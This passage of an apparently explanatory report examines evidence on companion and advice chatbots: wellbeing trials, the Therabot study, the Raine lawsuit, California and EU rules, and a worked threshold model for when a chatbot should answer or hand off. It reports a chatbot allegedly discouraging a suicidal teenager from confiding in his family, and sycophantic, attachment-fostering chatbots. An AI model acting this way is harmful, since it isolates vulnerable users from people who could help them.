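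Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger trial that varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

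In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet those with a warm version were sadder when their conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. The researchers conclude that people can come to want such a companion more while enjoying it less. A developer who surveys users on the first day will therefore overestimate how much they will like a chatbot's warmth a month later.

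### What the MIT and OpenAI study found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. News coverage often presents the experiment as proof that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely.

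The first version of the paper reported that people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than those who used text, after adjusting for how long they talked. But the voice made people talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 by text, so adjusting for time undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned chatbots or topics on any of the four measures.

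People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they weren't assigned to use it more. Loneliness may have led some of them to talk to ChatGPT longer, which would produce the same pattern. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes.

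### Following people for a year

Studies from 2026 followed people for longer, but without random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later tended to feel more emotionally isolated, but the survey measured this isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, while chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

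A second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is what we would expect if chatbots replace some human company.

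The links are weak, though. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with a decrease of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people, and a decrease of one standard deviation in that time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an effect of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in themselves. The researchers also measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the results can't show which came first. Someone who has moved to a new town and lost touch with friends may be both unhappier and more likely to open the app.

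Some people may be badly affected even when the average user is not. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that well-being was lower among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. Companions might seem most useful to these people, but they are also the most likely to seek support because they are already struggling. Only a trial that randomly gave some isolated people a companion could show whether the companions lowered their well-being or people with lower well-being turned to companions.

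### Therabot, with clinicians reading along

The most encouraging results come from Therabot, a chatbot that a university built for treatment. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, giving 106 the chatbot and putting 104 on a waiting list. Therabot generated its own replies, unlike the version of Tessa that succeeded in its trial.

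Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups. Dartmouth, which developed Therabot, reports in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety, and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. Those figures include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Scores on the depression questionnaire fell by 7.9 points in eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 on the waiting list, so about half of the improvement might have come without it.

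The remaining half is still a substantial benefit, especially since almost three quarters of the users were getting no other treatment. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a fairer test of the chatbot itself would give the comparison group something else to do, as the trials with journals and word games did.

Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so bad replies were rare, but staff stepped in over safety once for every seven users. A service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions over the same period. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

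No clinician supervises the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for support. Stokel-Walker describes research at Stanford University in which therapy chatbots showed stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia, and one missed an indirect sign that a user was suicidal. Therabot's results are good evidence for building such a system with supervision, but we can learn little from them about what happens to someone who confides in ChatGPT.

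### Less practice at asking, or a first step towards it?

Asking a friend for help takes some skill and nerve, because you have to pick the person and the moment and risk being a nuisance. A person who takes every small trouble to a chatbot gets less practice at asking for help. Their friends also learn less about them, and may feel less free to ask for help in return.

Agreeable chatbots could make this worse by raising people's expectations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an agreeable AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The title states the main finding, which is more informative than a survey of heavy users because participants did not choose their AI. If agreeableness is the cause,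 developers can address it and still offer chatbots that give advice.

A chatbot can also help someone approach another person. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks the preparation helped them work out how to begin. The English chatbot that helped patients refer themselves for talking therapy also led them to a person.

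In Uswitch's survey, 21% of users said they opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, and 16% said less. People are poor judges of such changes in themselves, but the similar percentages suggest that both happen. The effect probably depends a lot on what the user is trying to do. Someone who asks a chatbot how to tell their sister something is practicing for that conversation, while someone who gets enough comfort from the chatbot may no longer have a reason to call her.

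Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl estimated from audio recordings that people spoke 28% fewer words a day in 2019 than in 2005. ChatGPT did not come out until 2022, so chatbots are not to blame for the whole decline in conversation. Many people who now confide in a chatbot had already lost some of the company it might replace. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

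### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Stokel-Walker reports that they allege ChatGPT became his main confidant within weeks of when he started using it in September 2024. According to the lawsuit, he wrote that he wanted someone to notice the danger he was in and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from letting his family see it and replied, "let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you".

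According to Stokel-Walker, the boy's father testified to the US Senate that the company's software had marked 377 of his son's messages as being about self-harm, but that nobody at the company had alerted the family or the authorities.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it. In June 2026, Stokel-Walker still described the family's account as allegations. Other families have brought similar cases. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted new complaints from eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in one week, though these raise a wider range of issues.

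The two accounts of ChatGPT's replies don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still, in another reply, discourage someone from telling his family. If the father's testimony is right, the software detected the danger but nobody who could act on it found out. A school counsellor who had heard the same things would have been expected to call the parents.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, trained staff can review signs of serious distress and alert the parent. These alerts provide the missing hand-off from the chatbot to a person. But teenagers may confide in a chatbot because their parents won't find out, and some may stop confiding at all if they expect an alert.

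Doing this for every user would be a large task. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If one trained reviewer could assess 250 people a week, the company would need about 4,800 reviewers. Many flagged users would not be in immediate danger, and a mistaken call to the police can do harm.

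### What California requires of companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts those that a business uses only for customer service, among others. As signed, the law requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
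- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that involves suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services

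People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires reminders for users of all ages. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, saying it could ban minors from using such products altogether.

Few users seem to make the mistake that the reminders address, which is thinking the chatbot is a person. People in the experiments knew they were talking to a program, and it still made them feel better or become attached to it. A break after three hours may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but few people in the trials talked for nearly that long.

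The duty to refer people to a crisis service is more useful, but the person in danger still has to contact the service. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already given Adam Raine such referrals more than 100 times. The annual reports will count referrals without showing whether anyone called or got help, a weakness similar to that of the containment rate in customer service.

The law's effect also depends heavily on which products it covers. Character.AI clearly meets the definition. ChatGPT can also sustain a friendly relationship over many conversations, but its maker can argue that it is a general assistant. If courts accepted that argument, the law would not cover the products that most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey were using for support.

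## How can such a system be deployed carefully?

Laws like California's set minimum requirements for some products. Deployers still have to decide whether to use a chatbot at all and which questions it should answer, and they have received conflicting advice since the 1970s.

### What the critics object to

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. He granted that a computer may sometimes reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

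The computer scientist John McCarthy, reviewing Weizenbaum's book, saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, as he thought many surgeons came to see their patients. He also wrote that he saw no way to set an upper limit on computer intelligence, so his objection applies to better models too.

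His fear about patients is partly a prediction that researchers could test. Therabot's trial measured symptoms, so it doesn't show how users saw themselves. Some patients in England found it easier to refer themselves for therapy through a chatbot because no person was involved, which suggests that a machine doesn't always make people feel like objects. His rule that computers should not get tasks "that demand wisdom" is also hard to apply, since a question about benefits may need only arithmetic for one caller but much wisdom for another.

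Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, objects mainly to using language models as general sources of knowledge. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that such models, which they called "stochastic parrots", string words together without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the coherence.

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) objects to a proposal by Google researchers that search engines answer questions directly, as a "domain expert" would. It argues that the model understands nothing, a point Bender repeated in UW News' *Q&A* (2022). It also argues that people who search learn where information comes from and how sources disagree, which a single answer hides. In 2021, Google's answer box responded to a search for the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. The question has no right answer, so a more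 accurate model would not have helped.

After ChatGPT came out, Bender and Shah, in *All-knowing machines are a fantasy*, called language models "unsuitable as sources of knowledge". That is now too strong as a general claim, because the best models answer many hard factual questions correctly. Their point about hidden sources holds up better. People in Quebec who asked ChatGPT for voting advice might have been more careful if they had known how much of it came from one hobbyist's website. Bender doesn't reject every use of language systems. She told MIT Technology Review (2022) that she uses the voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units in recipes.

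In 2023 Kenneth Church, who works on language technology, and Richard Yue proposed looking for uses that can tolerate a machine that is more fluent than trustworthy. A follow-up column, *Emerging trends* (2024), pointed out that people could check a chatbot's answers by searching the web, but that fact-checking "is hard work, and probably won't happen as much as it should". It is therefore better to choose tasks where the answers are easy to check. In another *Emerging trends* column, Church (2025) recommends using the chatbot as a modern thesaurus. A writer who asks for another word for "big" can see at a glance whether the suggestion fits.

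### The cost of waiting

Restraint also harms people, especially those with no adviser. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recalls that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan believed in the idea. The shortage of help they had in mind still exists, and not only in therapy. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

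Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* argues for far more testing before release, because an untested chatbot looks the same as a tested one. It concedes that slower deployment delays access for people whom existing services fail, but calls the alternative "indefensible" without estimating the harm from either. A deployer would need both estimates, and the harm from delay is especially hard to measure because people who never got advice don't appear in anyone's records.

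The case against waiting is strong when people would otherwise get no help, but much weaker when a company wants to replace staff it already has. An airline that closes its telephone line can't defend its chatbot by saying that customers have nobody else to ask.

### When should the chatbot answer?

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare these positions. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a question or hand it to a member of staff, and that it has a probability *p* of answering correctly. A right answer is worth *B* to the person, a wrong one costs *C*, and a hand-off costs *H*, all compared with leaving the person where they started. On average, answering is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* and handing off is worth −*H*. The chatbot should therefore answer only if

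*p* > (*C* − *H*)/(*B* + *C*)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and a hand-off scores −0.5, the confidence threshold for answering is 8.5/10, or 0.85. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks follow the same rule but score a hand-off as 0, which would raise the threshold here to 0.9.

In this table a right answer is always worth 1.

| Task | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a hand-off | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
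|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a synonym | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Give opening hours | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Explain a refund rule | 9 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Explain a refund rule when no staff are available | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| Give the deadline for an appeal | 99 | 0.5 | 98.5% |

Church's advice amounts to choosing tasks like finding a synonym, where a wrong answer causes less trouble than asking somebody else would. The argument about access applies when there are no staff to ask. A "hand-off" then leaves the person without help, so it becomes reasonable to accept a less reliable answer.

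Weizenbaum thought that a machine could do damage even when its answer was right. If every answer does damage *W*, the threshold becomes (*C* − *H* + *W*)/(*B* + *C*). With the ordinary refund figures, the threshold reaches 100% when *W* is 1.5, and above that no model is accurate enough. Bender and Shah's example of the ugliest language has no right answer, so there is no *p* to estimate.

### Why the numbers are hard to find

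The value of a right answer depends on what would have happened without it. Telling someone the correct refund rule helps them much more if they would otherwise have given up than if they would have found it on the website a minute later.

The cost of a wrong answer varies even more. If a chatbot wrongly tells two people that their savings are too high for a benefit, one may lose thousands of pounds and the other nothing, because she would not have qualified anyway. Deployers also bear little of this cost. Air Canada would have paid nothing for its chatbot's mistake if Moffatt had given up, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold much too low.

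The penalty for a hand-off has to reflect how often staff then answer correctly. Suppose the caller loses 0.5 by waiting and staff then give the right answer 98% of the time. Handing off is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.3, so *H* is −0.3 and the threshold rises to 93%. More accurate staff raise the threshold the chatbot has to meet before it should answer in their place.

The chance of being right is the hardest number to estimate, because the rule requires it for each particular answer and a test measures only average accuracy. Even that average is uncertain, since 90 right answers out of 100 could plausibly reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 94%, a range that includes the 85% threshold. The model's own confidence is specific to the question, but it is often too high. If a model reports 90% confidence on refund questions that it gets right 75% of the time, it will answer them,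 for an average value of 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5. That loss is three times the 0.5 lost by handing them off.

Rough numbers are still useful, because doubling the harm assigned to a wrong refund answer from 9 to 18 raises the threshold only from 85% to 92%. A deployer who can't estimate either kind of harm can still see that an answer about an appeal deadline needs far more certainty than one about opening hours.

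### Narrow scope and good documents

These estimates are easier to make for a chatbot that covers only a few subjects. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) credits ordinary virtual assistants with a limited ability to recognise what a user wants, because they only have to match the request to one of the actions they can take. She credits ChatGPT with no such ability.

The best evidence for keeping a system's scope narrow is the trial of the scripted version of Tessa. The trial didn't compare Tessa with a broader chatbot, so it can't show how much of Tessa's success came from its narrow scope.

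Users also tend not to know a chatbot's limits. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, observed that Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, while many others took it for a general solution. A limit protects people only if the chatbot enforces it by declining other questions or passing them on, which the altered Tessa did not do.

On the subjects it covers, a chatbot can use retrieval, which means looking up passages in a set of documents and answering from those instead of from memory. Web search halved one model's rate of unsupported claims in Fan and colleagues' test, but some errors remain. The system may find a passage that is outdated or lacks the answer, or two passages that contradict each other.

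Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten of each of five types. Some questions came with a passage that answered them, some with a passage on the right topic that didn't, and some with two sources that gave different answers. The models should have declined to answer the ten questions whose passage lacked the answer and the ten with conflicting sources. With no special instructions, GPT-4o-mini answered three of the first group and all ten of the second.

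Telling GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to decline when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of these errors. But each model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered.

Hintsanen also built an automatic gate, which works as follows:

1. The program generates three answers to the question and scores how far they agree.
2. It rewords the question and scores how similar the new answer is.
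3. It scores how many of the answer's main words appear in the source.
4. It averages the three scores and blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

The gate never blocked a question that the sources could answer. But with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it let through seven of the ten answers based on conflicting sources. The model had relied on only one source, so its answer was consistent and used that source's words. Even the lowest scores that Hintsanen reports for such answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) average 0.46, just enough to pass.

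Combining the instruction with the gate reduced the share of questions that a model wrongly answered to between 0% and 4%. The instruction alone had done just as well for the two better models. The gate was more useful with GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction on only 62 of 100 questions that came with no source, whereas the gate blocked all 100. A company that runs a cheap model may therefore need both, though the gate requires the model to generate at least four answers for each one sent. The experiment is small, so one question changes the rate for its type by ten percentage points.

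A gate like this can't identify which of two refund pages is current. Somebody has to delete the old one, which is probably the cheapest precaution for a company that uses retrieval.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also reward a model during training for saying "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried different rewards for declining to answer.

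With a reward of 0.3 for declining, the larger model, Qwen-3-4B, gave about a third as many wrong answers as before. It also gave far fewer right ones and left 41% of the questions unanswered. The last two columns of the table show the deployment rule applied to these results, with a right answer scored as 1 and a hand-off as −0.5.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average value if an error costs 1 | If an error costs 9 |
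|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 32.5% | not an option | 0.35 | −2.25 |
| After training | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| Hand off every question | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.50 | −0.50 |

So training a weak model to decline is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does nine times as much, the trained model does much better than the untrained one, but it still isn't good enough for such a high-stakes service, because the deployer would do better to send every question to staff.

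The size of the reward for declining also matters. Under this scoring, a reward of 0.3 makes answering worthwhile at 65% confidence or higher, and raising that threshold to 85% would take a reward of 0.7. But the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, already declined every question at 0.3. A model that is right less than half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gains little by answering.

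On open-ended maths problems, rewards alone did not teach the language model Granite to decline to answer. It almost never produced "I don't know", so there was almost nothing to reward. After the researchers trained it on examples of that response, its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions per set, and their models are tiny by current standards. But Gemini 4 Carbon, a large model, declines most of the hard questions it can't answer and still gets more than half of the test right. A deployer who can't train a model can at least choose one that behaves this way.

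### Trials with real users, repeated after changes

A chatbot that does well in tests may still fail with users, as Bean and colleagues found when simulated patients did better than real people. *Deceptive AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi, 2023) proposes studying ChatGPT "in the wild", with users taking part, and assessing its risks from design through continuous use. The paper doesn't test whether this prevents harm.

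A useful trial includes the people who will find the service hardest to use. The Stanford Law School article gives the example of testers who play a distressed user with vaguely worded symptoms and discover that the chatbot responds with cheerful reassurance. Such role-play takes little effort and finds some failures early, but testers know what a good question looks like. Few would think to type "kid 5 year old", which New York's chatbot could not handle.

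The trial also has to measure what people do after they get an answer. A tenant may call an answer clear and helpful but then send the wrong form, which the deployer can catch only by checking the form.

A test result holds only for the version tested. NEDA learned this from Tessa, and a chatbot can change in less obvious ways, such as when a supplier updates the model or a colleague edits one of the documents. After each change, the deployer should rerun the old questions, add some new ones, and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only the total scores could miss eight new mistakes if the update also fixed eight old ones, since the score could be 190 out of 200 both times.

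### Gradual release, monitoring and complaints

Releasing a chatbot to a few people first limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. If a service gets 100,000 questions a month and 3% of the answers are wrong, opening it to 1% of users produces about 1,000 questions and 30 wrong answers in the first month, instead of 3,000 wrong answers. A fault that affects one question in 500 has an 86% chance of turning up in those 1,000 questions. Somebody has to read the answers, though, because a fault that nobody notices will reach everyone at the next stage.

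Choosing the first users at random is better than asking for volunteers, who are likely to be more comfortable with technology. Random selection also lets the deployer compare these users' outcomes with those of people who still use the telephone line. Good evidence on replacing staff with chatbots is scarce, and companies that release a product in stages could produce it at little extra cost.

After the release, someone who knows the subject has to keep checking a random sample of answers for errors. A sample of 100 answers a month will usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, so the deployer depends on complaints to find rare errors. The deployer should also decide before the release what would make it switch the chatbot off. MyCity's managers kept theirs online for almost two years after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice.

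Complaints about a chatbot help only if they reach someone who can correct it. They can then do more good than complaints about a call centre clerk, because it's hard to trace everyone a clerk misinformed. If a chatbot gives out the wrong refund rule, a company with good logs can search for that answer and write to every customer who received it. To do this, the company needs contact details and permission to keep the conversations, which some users will reasonably refuse.

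### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The European Union's AI Act requires companies and public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. This includes a council that commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it. Providers must inform people clearly and from the start of the first interaction.

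The duty covers AI systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange directly with people. Systems that only give automated responses, probably including old telephone menus, fall outside it. The duty also does not apply if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are talking to AI, but the Commission wants authorities to interpret this exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

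The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. The amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

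The amendment also weakened a duty that matters for preventing honest mistakes. The original Act required deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, while the new version requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy.

Disclosure can correct the belief that a person is answering, which is worth doing because people in short chats often can't tell. The Commission also expects disclosure to help people "calibrate their trust", but this is more doubtful, because someone who learns that a machine wrote an answer about refunds still doesn't know whether the answer is right. The notice also doesn't give them a way to reach a person, which the California and New York rules address.

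Another part of the Act may do more to prevent errors. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters such as public services or health, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, so a spelling check doesn't count. Reviewers miss errors, but the rule gives a public office a reason to have an expert read a machine-written guide before publishing it.

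### An invented example: a benefits-advice line

A British council might run a telephone line for questions about benefits. Callers who don't get through may lose money they are entitled to. The consultancy Policy in Practice estimated in 2024 that people in Britain leave about £23 billion in benefits and other support unclaimed each year.

The line receives 10,000 calls a month. Calls take 12 minutes on average, so answering them all would take 2,000 hours, but the staff have only 1,000. Half the callers give up. The council considers a chatbot and tests it on 200 questions of each routine type, counting a right answer as 1 and a hand-off as 0.5.

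| Question | Calls a month | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Right in tests | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and forms | 4,000 | 1 | 25% | 98% | Chatbot |
| General rules, such as savings limits | 3,000 | 9 | 85% | 93% | Chatbot, from the official guide |
| Whether this caller qualifies | 2,000 | 19 | 92.5% | 85% | Staff |
| Appeal deadlines | 800 | 99 | 98.5% | 97% | Staff |
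| No money for food or rent | 200 | not estimated | none | not tested | Staff, immediately |

When a caller can't buy food, a person has to find out what has happened and decide what the council can do that day, so the council doesn't calculate a threshold for these callers. This is the sort of task Weizenbaum had in mind. The chatbot still has to recognise these callers, and it will miss some, such as a man who only asks when the office opens. The council therefore lets every caller reach staff at any point in the conversation.

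The 3,000 calls that go to staff are the difficult ones and take 20 minutes each, or 1,000 hours in all. The council can just about answer everyone, as long as it doesn't cut any jobs.

Then an adviser reads the wrong answers about general rules and notices that many concern people who have recently moved from abroad. These people make 300 of the 3,000 calls, and the chatbot gets only 70% of their questions right, compared with about 96% for everyone else. The chatbot should not be answering this group's questions, but the problem was hidden in the 93% average. Sending these callers to staff prevents 90 wrong answers a month but takes another 100 hours, which the staff don't have.

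If the council does nothing about the shortage, the queue grows and each hand-off becomes a greater burden on callers. Once that burden reaches 2.5, the threshold for general rules drops to 65%, and under the formula the chatbot should answer people who have moved from abroad after all. The arithmetic is correct if the shortage continues, but the council can instead pay for the extra 100 hours.

The council wants three more months to test the chatbot's answers about the general rules with real callers. Holding back the whole chatbot for that time would leave about 15,000 more calls unanswered, so the council releases the answers on opening hours and forms straight away. Staff spent about six minutes on each call about hours and forms, and without those calls they can answer 3,750 of the remaining 6,000 calls a month. Unanswered calls over the three months fall to about 6,750, and most of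 the chatbot's mistakes in that time lead to a wasted trip.

After the trial, the council gives a random tenth of callers the chatbot for questions about general rules. Two months later, it checks whether they claimed what they were owed as often as other callers did. The chatbot's first message tells callers that it is a machine and can't see their claim, and explains how to reach an adviser.

Many benefit rates change in April. Before then, an adviser updates the guide and removes last year's version, and the council reruns its test questions with the new figures. Staff answer questions about the rates until the council has the results.
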